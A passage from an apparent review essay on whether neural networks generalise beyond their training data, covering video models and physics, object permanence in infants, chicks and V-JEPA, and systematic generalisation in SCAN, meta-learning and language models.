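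For the ball moving at constant speed, the largest of the three main networks, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range. This was almost perfect, since measuring the speed in a correct video already gives an error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, and neither did increasing the networks from 22 million to 310 million weights.

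The law here is the orbit equation without the star's pull. At any speed, the next position is twice the current one minus the previous one. This rule is linear in coordinates, and a ReLU network can learn to extrapolate it correctly if its training data are varied enough. The video networks, however, had to learn the rule from pixels.

Kang and colleagues also removed speeds from the middle of the training range. When the training videos covered only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, a ball that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those two ranges. With a narrower gap, the network mostly kept the right speed. In the collision videos, errors were small for missing combinations of speeds that were surrounded by training cases, and large for combinations outside the region the training cases covered.

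The team argues that the networks imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. They trained one network on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same videos plus mirror images in which the balls moved left. When tested on slower balls moving right, the first network predicted speeds that were too high, and the second sometimes predicted that the balls would turn round. The reversals fit the team's explanation only if the "closest" example is not the one closest in velocity, because a ball moving right at 1.0 differs by 1.5 from one moving right at 2.5, but by 3.5 from one moving left at 2.5.

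In other tests, colour mattered most in the comparison, followed by size, speed and then shape. A network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, and this happened in all 1,400 tests of this kind.

The networks handled some other new combinations well. One was trained on scenes where either a red ball or a blue square moved while the other stood still, and it correctly generated both moving at once. In a larger experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. The team trained a network on some of these, and people then judged its videos of ten combinations left out of training.

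| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the table does not separate their effects. But the network trained on six combinations produced implausible videos only 3% of the time on those six, which suggests that it was limited more by the variety of its training videos than by their number. Even the smallest training set included every pair of object types, so the experiment tested recombination, and its results do not conflict with the failures at speeds outside the training range.

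Assessments of commercial video generators have varied since then. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) found that twelve leading models still struggled to produce physically plausible motion. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) is more favourable, and mentions that Google's Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity and momentum. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that such models capture regularities like objects falling and liquids flowing, but that nothing in them enforces the laws of physics. Two 2026 benchmarks cited in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong models break conservation laws and create energy from nothing. These results may not show how well the models generalise beyond their training data, since the realistic basketball may reflect many similar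 training videos and the failures may involve familiar scenes.

### Why a law reaches further than a fitted curve

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) offer a formal explanation in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, based on differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. The sine wave satisfies *y*″ = −*y*, so the further the curve is from zero, the more strongly it bends back. This equation and a starting point determine the whole curve. Newton's law likewise gives a short equation for a planet's motion, and different starting points produce every ellipse as well as the paths of comets that never return.

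A neural network also satisfies a differential equation, but the equation may be very long. Dakhmouche and Gorji proved this for networks with one input and units that level off for large inputs. The equation may involve as many successive rates of change as the network has hidden units. For a network with three layers of 16 units, that is up to 48, while a sine wave's equation involves only two. They also proved that the output of such a network must level off far from the training data, as the sine network's did, so it cannot continue a sine wave forever. The proof does not cover ReLU networks or transformers, so it does not directly explain the orbit and video results.

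The suggested improvement is to add together several networks of different depths. This reduced the average error beyond the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine wave, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for a curve that does level off. The combined network is made of the same units, so its output must also eventually level off, and the improvement can last only for a limited distance.

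Wang and colleagues instead built the general form of a physical law into their networks. They specified, for example, that motion derives from an energy function, that friction can only remove energy, and where a quantity such as charge or gravity enters the equations. The networks learned that function and the amount of friction from data. With about 9,000 weights, they remained stable over runs 100 times as long as their training sequences and gave correct predictions for values of charge or gravity outside the training range. Networks of the same size without this structure did no better than chance.

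This is a stronger assumption than Liu and colleagues' three biases, because it includes knowledge of physics in general, though not of the particular system. It also makes the extrapolation possible. If a designer specifies that the force is proportional to charge, a network that has learned the force at one charge can calculate it at any other. As with the sine wave, data from inside the range could not have shown that this proportionality holds outside it. When the researchers changed a quantity whose role they had not specified, the errors were between 7 and a billion times larger than within the training range, but networks that received the missing part of the equation succeeded.

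## Whether knowledge of objects is innate or learned: infants, chicks and video models

Many psychologists think that infants are born with some simple knowledge of physics, possibly including *object permanence*, the expectation that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack it until they are eight or nine months old, because younger ones do not search for a hidden toy. But a younger infant might know where the toy is without being able to organise a search, so later psychologists looked for a test that requires no searching.

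### Core knowledge and the drawbridge experiment

In *What Babies Know*, Spelke (2022) argues that human knowledge grows out of six core systems, which represent objects, places, number, geometrical forms, agents and social partners. Each system covers one of these subjects, emerges early, and works automatically and unconsciously. The systems are ancient, so other animals share them, and they continue to work in adults everywhere. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), Spelke places them between perception and explicit belief. The object system represents bodies that hold together, move on connected paths and do not pass through one another, whatever their colour or use.

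Some of these marks are weak evidence that a system is innate. Infants everywhere have much the same early experience of objects, so they might all learn the same things at about the same age.

Much of the evidence comes from the *violation-of-expectation* method. An infant watches a possible event and an impossible one, and psychologists take longer looking at the impossible event as a sign of surprise. Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a classic example in 1985. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, where it would be hidden as the screen rose. The screen either stopped when it reached the box, which was the possible event, or swung through the full 180 degrees, which was the impossible one. The infants looked longer at the impossible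 event, although they had already seen that movement many times. A control experiment with the box beside the screen, out of its way, supported the view that the infants were reacting to the hidden box.

Other psychologists have disputed this. In 1999, Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer repeated the experiment without first letting the infants get bored with the full swing. The infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not there was a box, and by about the same amount. Rivera and colleagues concluded that infants simply prefer to watch more movement. The drawbridge experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own, but there is other evidence, such as five-month-olds reaching in the dark for objects they can no longer see.

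Research on infants' social knowledge has had a clearer setback. In a well-known 2007 experiment, infants preferred a character that helped another climb a hill over one that pushed the climber down. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 500 infants, about half chose the helper, as expected by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about other findings from small infant studies, though it doesn't affect the evidence about objects.

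### The general argument for innate concepts

In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis (2024) defend a more general nativism about concepts, which they call rationalism. Perhaps the strongest general argument for it is the *poverty of the stimulus*. A young learner's experience fits many concepts, yet learners all arrive at the same one, early and without anyone correcting them. Something in the learner must therefore favour that concept.

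Suppose an infant sees a ball roll behind a sofa and come out at the other end. This fits the idea that it is the same ball throughout, but also the idea that balls stop existing behind sofas and exact copies appear at the far end. Watching more balls go behind more sofas will not decide between the two ideas, just as seeing more green emeralds will not decide between "green" and "grue".

This argument shows only that infants have an inductive bias, as every learner must. Nativism also requires the bias to be specific to a subject matter, and a general preference for smooth and simple continuations might equally favour the hypothesis that the ball continues to exist. An empiricist can therefore accept the argument and deny that infants start with a concept of an object. In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, a commentary on Spelke's book, Margolis and Laurence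 (2024) think that her six systems are too few and that the poverty of the stimulus is a reason to posit more innate structure.

Studies of infants can hardly settle whether knowledge of objects is innate or learned. By five months, an infant has seen people and things disappear and return many times, so an innate expectation that objects persist would look the same as a learned one. Researchers cannot test which it is by raising infants who never see such events.

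### Chicks in a world where objects do not persist

In *controlled rearing*, psychologists control everything a chick sees from hatching onward. They hatch each chick in darkness and carry it to its chamber using night-vision goggles. Chicks suit this method because they see and walk soon after hatching. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues used chambers with a display on each of two opposite walls and no solid objects. Even the food was loose grain, because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape.

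The method relies on imprinting, a chick's tendency to become attached to the first moving thing it sees and to stay close to it. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a single virtual object that moved around an empty virtual room, where nothing ever hid it. In the tests, two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the object either moved behind one or stayed still while a screen slid in front of it. In the second case, the screen then slid back to its place with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera recorded where the chick went.

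In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did so when the screen had moved. The test was out-of-distribution in a strict sense, because the experimenters knew everything the chicks had seen before the tests began, which never included one thing hiding another.

The second experiment tested whether contrary experience could override the expectation. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where the object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens dropped. Another four grew up in an unnatural world, where it always reappeared behind the opposite screen. The unnatural rule was just as predictable as the natural one, and each chick saw thousands of examples. In the tests, the screens never dropped. A chick that had learned the unnatural rule should have gone to the opposite screen,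 but all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen where the object had disappeared.

This result separates the two explanations, which infant studies cannot do, because a learner that simply adapted to what it saw would have behaved differently in the two worlds. Each world had only four chicks, though each chick completed more than 1,600 trials on average. A more serious worry is that a chick would pass the second experiment by going wherever it last saw the object, without expecting anything about hidden objects. That rule does not explain how chicks passed the trials in the first experiment where the screen moved, because they last saw the object in the middle of the room. They might still have passed those trials by following whatever had covered the object.

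The experiments also do not show that experience is irrelevant. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. So chicks do learn from violations they can see, though apparently not from hidden ones.

An expectation present at hatching may still have been learned. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) criticise Spelke for treating core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in the individual. Wood and colleagues suggest one possible mechanism. Before an animal opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina. Each wave holds together and moves along a connected path, much as an object does. Brains also strengthen connections between cells that fire in close succession. Together, the waves and this strengthening might train the visual system to expect lasting objects. A critical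 period, after which learning slows or stops, might then make the expectation resistant to change. In that case, the chick would have learned object permanence inside the egg, by a general method, from data its own body produced. It is unclear whether this would support nativism or empiricism.

### What a transformer learns from a chick's view

The same laboratory has used chicks to argue that general learning can achieve a great deal. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, started from an earlier experiment in which each chick grew up with one of two objects, which turned through only 60 degrees. The chicks later recognised their object from 11 new viewpoint ranges. The task was hard because turning an object could change its image more than replacing it with the other object did.

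Pandey and colleagues moved a simulated chick around a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 small images for each of the four conditions in which the real chicks had grown up. At ten images a second, that is a little over two hours of vision. They trained transformers on these images without labels, making the representations of images within 300 milliseconds of each other more alike and those of other images less alike. This bias towards grouping images that are close in time is useful because whatever is in front of the eyes usually stays there for a moment, but it contains no information about objects. All the transformers then recognised the object from new views at least as well as the chicks had, although the smallest did worse than the others.

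The comparison favoured the transformers because they had more help than the chicks. To get each network's answer, the team trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of view, then tested it on the remaining one. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one range before their tests. The experiment therefore supports the claim that very narrow experience can produce a useful description of an object better than it supports the claim that transformers and chicks learn equally well. It also tested recognition rather than object permanence.

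### A video model that registers surprise

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested object permanence more directly in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Their team included Yann LeCun, who had debated innateness with Marcus in 2017. They studied V-JEPA, a video model trained with two networks. The encoder turns video into lists of numbers. During training, the program hides large blocks of each video, and the predictor uses the encoder's numbers for the visible part to predict its numbers for the hidden part. Because the model predicts these numbers instead of pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

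After training, the researchers gave the model the start of a video and compared its prediction with what came next. If *p* is the predicted list of numbers and *q* is the list that the encoder produces from the actual continuation, the surprise is

*S* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>|

The tests used pairs of videos that matched except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model passed a pair if its average prediction error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. The main version scored 98% on IntPhys (simple computer-generated scenes), 66% on GRASP (also simulated) and 62% on InfLevel (real film).

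To break the results down by property, the team trained a smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. Training clearly helped on these properties.

| Test | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuous motion | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
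| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuous motion | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training made no clear difference to the model's performance on solidity, collisions or constant colour in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures may come from the model's short memory, because those tests depend on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. Short memory does not explain the failure on solidity in GRASP.

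VideoMAEv2, a model that predicted pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting in an abstract space is the key factor. However, the comparison does not isolate that factor, because the pixel model learned from different videos and the language models had to say in words which video was impossible.

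V-JEPA needed little variety in its training data. It still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property when it was trained on only 128 hours of video. But it processed those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video, whereas an infant sees much more varied material and sees each moment only once.

### Whether V-JEPA makes core knowledge unnecessary

Garrido and colleagues argue that core knowledge doesn't need to be built in. Their design supports them on one point, because V-JEPA was given no concept of an object, and its training task of filling in hidden parts of a signal would be just as useful for sound. Its biases are therefore general by Buckner's standard. The animated test scenes also looked unlike the tutorials and sports clips it was trained on, but the principle was familiar, since ordinary videos often show objects passing behind others and reappearing. V-JEPA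 generalized an expectation from one visual style to another, whereas the chicks in the first experiment had never seen anything hidden.

Models soon scored much worse on harder tests. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built more realistic scenes and found most models at chance, while people were nearly perfect. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used the same test to see whether training on a child's view of the world would help. They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50%, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, a later version trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, 54% for Garrido and colleagues' 128-hour model, and about 96% for people. Su and colleagues suspect that children also learn from moving around and handling things, which video alone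 leaves out. They add that 472 hours is far less than a child sees.

It is also unclear what the surprise scores measure. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a falling ball with either a solid platform or an opening below it. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal above the platform and impossible above the opening, but V-JEPA 2 had a larger prediction error for stopping in both cases. An experimenter who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model understands that unsupported things fall. The platform results show that it was reacting to the motion. Rivera and colleagues raised the same objection to the drawbridge experiment.

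Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the prediction error rises where the impossible event occurs. The head-camera model from Su and colleagues' study got about 80% on continuous motion using the whole picture, but only 54% using just the relevant region. With the same change, the score of a much larger V-JEPA model, trained on two million varied videos, rose from about 68% to 73%. So some good scores, but not all, come from outside the relevant region.

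The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Garrido and colleagues make. V-JEPA seems to have learned from video that objects persist and keep their shape, at least in simple scenes, but it has not learned that they are solid. Solidity is as central to Spelke's object system as permanence.

A different design has done better with film from children's head cameras. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the pixels of a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the later one. The network has to work out what things look like from the first frame and how they move from the few visible patches of the second. Trained on 868 hours of the children's film, it scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of how objects move when a hand pushes, lifts or separates them. A version trained on 132 hours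 from one child did about as well on most tasks. These results also count against Garrido and colleagues' view that a model must predict in an abstract space.

The physics test was fairly easy, because a prediction passed if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. It could not test object permanence, since the network sees only two frames. The researchers also built in more than a general ability to learn. To find an object's edges, their program moves one patch of the picture and uses the network to predict which other patches would move with it. This procedure treats an object as whatever moves together, an idea that is part of Spelke's account. Aw and colleagues accept that such procedures would have to be innate in a child, and call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the machinery is innate and the content is learned.

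Developers can also train video generators specifically on object permanence and solidity. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) offers 1.5 million computer-generated examples for this purpose. A model trained on them could do well on similar scenes without showing that ordinary experience is enough to learn either concept.

### Core knowledge tests for models that read and see

If core knowledge supports everything learned later, a system without it should have trouble with advanced tasks too. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested this by giving 230 models 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. One kind of question shows a ball under one of several cups, which then change places. The table gives some scores for people and two OpenAI models, one of which, o1, reasons at length before it answers.

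| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Seeing what others see | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
| Boundaries between objects | 85.7% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Understanding intentions | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Using tools | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.0% | 69.3% | 74.9% |

The models matched or beat people on some abilities that children develop late, but did much worse than people on several that develop early. Making the models larger did not solve this problem. Scores on seven of the nine early and middle abilities rose less with model size than scores on the late ones, and scores on understanding what others see fell as models got larger.

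Li and colleagues also altered 45 of the pictures so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that has the concept should get both versions right, but nearly all the models did noticeably better on one version than the other. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, as if answering from what such pictures usually show.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack core knowledge, but some of the failures may have another cause. Average accuracy rose by more than six points when the prompt included a short description of the concept, so the models apparently had some knowledge that they did not apply. The list of abilities also follows Piaget's stages more than Spelke's six systems. Piaget thought that children build these abilities through their own activity, so a model's failure to show them is not clear evidence that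 it lacks something innate.

The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and the scores should not be taken as a guide to current ones. The best models of late 2026 do well on Kelly and colleagues' easy visual questions, but those do not isolate object permanence. If current models now pass Li and colleagues' test as well, that would show that more or better training can supply what was missing, and if they still fail, the missing ingredient could be innate knowledge or simply years of looking at and handling things. (Designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have made a related assumption, that every test-taker should start with core knowledge.)

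### What can be learned and what animals learn

A cuckoo raised in a reed warbler's nest later calls like a cuckoo, without having learned the call from its parents. A neural network could learn the same call from recordings, which would show that the call is learnable but not that cuckoos learn it.

If V-JEPA learned object permanence from video, then a general learner can get it from experience, and nativists can no longer argue that it must be innate because it can't be learned. That removes one argument for innateness in animals but isn't evidence against it. Evolution may have built object permanence into chicks even though they could have learned it, because a chick that had to learn it first might lose its mother in the meantime.

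Finding out how animals acquire their concept of objects requires comparing them with networks on their mistakes and their resistance to contrary experience, as well as their successes. The unnatural world of the second chick experiment would be a good place to start. A network trained only on film from that world would probably come to expect the object behind the wrong screen, unlike the chicks, because its training rewards that prediction. If a network first trained on simulated retinal waves, and then made to learn more slowly from the same film, still expected the object where it had disappeared, Wood and colleagues' account of learning before hatching would become much more plausible.

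## Using a new word in a known sentence pattern

People expect any object to persist when it goes out of sight, even a kind they have never seen before. They also apply the patterns of their language to new words. Someone who learns the invented verb "to dax" can understand "dax twice" without first hearing the two words together. This ability seems modest, since it only takes a new combination of known parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called it *systematicity*, and argued in 1988 that neural networks lack it and so cannot be good models of the mind.

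### Why the network never produces a final 1

Marcus (1998) proposed a reason for the failure in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, using a larger version of the even-number copying task. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs learned to copy all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers when it trained on all of them. When it trained only on the even ones, it kept ending its answers in 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

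A smaller network shows why. It has four inputs, one for each digit, connected directly to four outputs. Output *j* is

*y*<sub>j</sub> = σ(*b*<sub>j</sub> + *w*<sub>1j</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2j</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3j</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4j</sub>*x*<sub>4</sub>)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The *w*'s are weights, and *b*<sub>j</sub> is a bias, which works like a weight from an input that is always 1. After each example, training changes the weight from input *i* to output *j* by

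η · (*t*<sub>j</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub>) · *y*<sub>j</sub>(1 − *y*<sub>j</sub>) · *x*<sub>i</sub>

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is the correct digit and η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.8 and every weight starts at 0, so that every output starts at 0.5. The first example is 1010. The table shows what it does to two of the outputs.

| Weight from | Change for the third output (correct digit 1) | Change for the last output (correct digit 0) |
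|---|---|---|
| Digit 1, which is 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Digit 2, which is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit 3, which is 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Digit 4, which is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Training continues with 0100, 1110 and 0000, over and over. The correct last digit is always 0, so each example lowers the last output's weights or leaves them alone. The weights from the fourth input never change, because that input is always 0. They are still 0 at the end of training, so 1111 has exactly the same effect on the network as 1110. The network has learned to answer 1110 with 1110, and it gives the same answer to 1111. (In practice, weights start at small random values, but the untrained ones are usually too small to change the result.)

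The formula for one output doesn't include the other outputs, so what the first three have learned about copying doesn't help the last one. Hidden layers don't solve this problem, because the connections from the last hidden layer to each output still learn separately.

Training on a different task doesn't remove this limit either. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) describes a network that learned to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1, but learned to copy only those that ended in 0. It still couldn't copy 1111, although it had often seen a final 1 when inverting. People can make this kind of transfer. If they learn that W X H becomes H X W, they will turn S O C into C O S.

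Marcus found the same failure with words. A network with a separate unit for each word learned sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", but it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". By his argument, training such a network on 999 words would not help it with the thousandth.

### Changing the code

The argument assumes that every digit or word has its own unit, with its own weights. One alternative is to share weights, as mentioned earlier. The network applies a single input and output unit to each digit in turn, so what it learns from the first three digits also holds for the last. Another is to feed the whole number into one unit as a quantity. A single weight of 1 then copies any number, but such a network can't learn an irregular list, such as which telephone number belongs to which person.

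A network can also represent words by features, such as their sounds, so that a new word consists of familiar features. But its output can be ambiguous when it has to give two answers at once. Suppose units 1 and 2 represent Arthur, 3 and 4 represent Victoria, 1 and 3 represent Penny, and 2 and 4 represent Mike. Then "Arthur and Victoria" activates the same four units as "Penny and Mike".

Marcus accepts that the sliding network works, but regards it as a way of carrying out the instruction "copy each digit". That is an operation on a *variable*, a placeholder that can hold any value. Marcus was arguing against the theory that the mind has no such operations, and concluded in the 1998 paper that the machinery for them must be innate, because training of this kind could not produce it.

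### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017) later tested systematicity on more capable networks. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, they built a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. The learner has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times.

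The table gives the best average score on each test among 180 versions of recurrent networks. Each network reads a command one word at a time and then produces the actions one at a time.

| Commands missing from training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which appeared only alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
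| Combinations with "jump", which appeared only alone | 1.2% |

The networks could recombine familiar pieces very well. In the random test, one network scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. "Turn left" was easy because the networks had seen its action in many sequences, including those for commands like "walk left", whereas they had seen the action for "jump" only by itself. One network's representation of "run" was close to that of "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is identical, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had apparently not learned that "jump" is the same kind of command as "run".

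A few examples did not fix this. The best network for this test, when also trained on eight combinations with "jump", got 38.3% of the remaining ones right. With 32 combinations, it got 88.4% right. Lake and Baroni expected people to need no such examples.

The 1.2% result is weaker evidence against networks than it seems. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had learned a real pattern in the data, where "jump" never combined with anything. Kempf and colleagues' image models made a similar mistake when they learned that sketches show only certain objects. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. The 2019 paper's own network, which processes syntax separately from the meanings of words, did substantially better than other recurrent networks.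 This suggests that a suitable built-in bias can partly make up for what the data do not determine.

### Practising on invented languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested another remedy, which was to let a network practise on many tasks with similar rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, carried this out and called it *meta-learning for compositionality*. It works as follows:

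1. A program invents a small language at random. Four words each stand for a colour, and three are function words that repeat or rearrange what the words around them stand for.
2. The program writes up to 14 study examples, each a phrase with its correct row of colours, and up to 10 queries, which are phrases without answers.
3. A standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights receives the study examples and a query, but not the rules, and produces a row of colours.
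4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words have different meanings. There are 100,000 languages in all.

"Dax" may mean red in one language and be a function word in the next, so storing its meaning in the weights doesn't help the network. The network has to infer the words' meanings from the study examples each time and then combine them.

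For the test, Lake and Baroni fixed the weights and used a language they had kept out of training. In this language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is therefore blue, green, red, green.

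Twenty-five people learned the same language from the same 14 examples and answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. The best of ten trained networks scored 82.4% when the experimenters sampled its answers from its output probabilities. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network scored 77.8%. A transformer of the same design trained only on the 14 examples got none of the queries exactly right.

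The close match with people was partly deliberate. In a fifth of the practice queries, the program replaced the correct answer with one that imitated a common human mistake, such as giving every word exactly one colour. Lake and Baroni chose that proportion to match the human error rate. When the networks gave their single most probable answer instead, the best network got everything right and the average was 92.9%. So the experiment is better evidence that a transformer can learn to be systematic than that people become systematic in the same way.

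People also brought their own biases. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of phrases in an unknown language without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words.

For SCAN, the practice tasks shuffled the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", while words such as "twice" and "and" kept theirs. The transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" combinations wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with practice. It still failed every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than it had seen in training. On COGS, which tests translation of English sentences into logical formulas, it made errors on 0.87% of the items with new words or new uses of words, and on every item with one of three new, more complex sentence structures.

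### Whether the novelty was trained for

One objection is that practice removed the novelty from the test. When the shuffling replaces "walk" with "jump", "walk twice" becomes "jump twice", so the network saw "jump" in combinations throughout its practice, though its meaning kept changing. The shuffling also showed the network that the six words were interchangeable, which the original test left the learner to work out. The score of 99.78% after this practice is therefore not comparable with the 1.2% without it.

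Lake and Baroni accept much of this. They conclude that the method works when a new task comes from the same distribution as the practice tasks, even if its queries lie outside the distribution of its own study examples. This explains why the network could handle longer answers in the invented language but not in SCAN. Practice answers in the invented languages could be up to eight colours long, so the test answers were longer than the study examples but not longer than the practice answers. SCAN's long commands needed more actions than any of the practice tasks.

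The supplement to their paper reports a harder test, in which Lake and Baroni found 26 function-word rules that had not occurred in any practice language. The network applied them correctly more than 99% of the time. These rules rearranged two words in the same general way as the practised ones, so the result extends to new rules of a known type. The network did less well at imitating human habits it hadn't practised. People usually assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they relax this assumption when other words in the examples share a meaning. Human participants followed the assumption in 68.2% of their answers, while the network followed it in 98.0%, whatever the examples showed.

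Irie and Lake (2024) defend training networks for the skill one wants in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that ordinary training neither rewards a network for generalising systematically nor lets it practise doing so, so its failure shows little about what it could learn. They make the same argument about forgetting. A network that learns one task after another usually forgets the earlier ones, but its training measures performance only on the current task. When Irie and colleagues trained a network on many short series of tasks and tested it on every task in each series, it learned to pick up new tasks without forgetting old ones.

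On this view, people have had practice at learning new words too. Children often have to use a new word in a sentence soon after meeting it, and they get better at learning words as they grow up. Language models get similar practice from text. A writer may introduce a term and use it again a few lines later, so a model that learns the term quickly will predict the later lines better.

This is a good reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a standard network did acquire the skill they thought networks lacked. It doesn't show that children acquire it this way. Irie and Lake know of no network that has succeeded after practising on the kind and amount of experience a child has, and language models are trained on trillions of words, while a child hears millions. They also accept that practice on one kind of problem probably won't carry over to a very different kind.

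### Variables inside a language model

Language models are a useful test of Marcus's claim about innateness, since nobody designs their training text to teach variables. The task comes from an infant experiment that Marcus describes in the 2003 chapter. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", or in the pattern ABB. They then heard both patterns in new syllables, and paid attention longer to the one they had not heard before. Marcus took this as evidence that infants extract rules about variables.

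Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested the language model Llama3-70B on these patterns in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built the examples from random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. After two complete examples, it finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

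The team then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. They found three types, which work in sequence:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the last token of each example with the two before it. They record whether it plays the part of A or B, but not which token it is.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use these records to predict whether A or B comes next.
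- *Retrieval heads*, in the late layers, find the token that plays that part in the unfinished example.

The main evidence comes from copying a head's activity from one prompt to another. For example, "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" both end in "cat", which plays A in the first pattern (ABA) and B in the second (ABB). If a head recorded only the word, copying its activity at the final "cat" from one prompt to the other would change nothing. For a fairly small number of heads, copying the activity pushed the model towards the answer that fits the other pattern.

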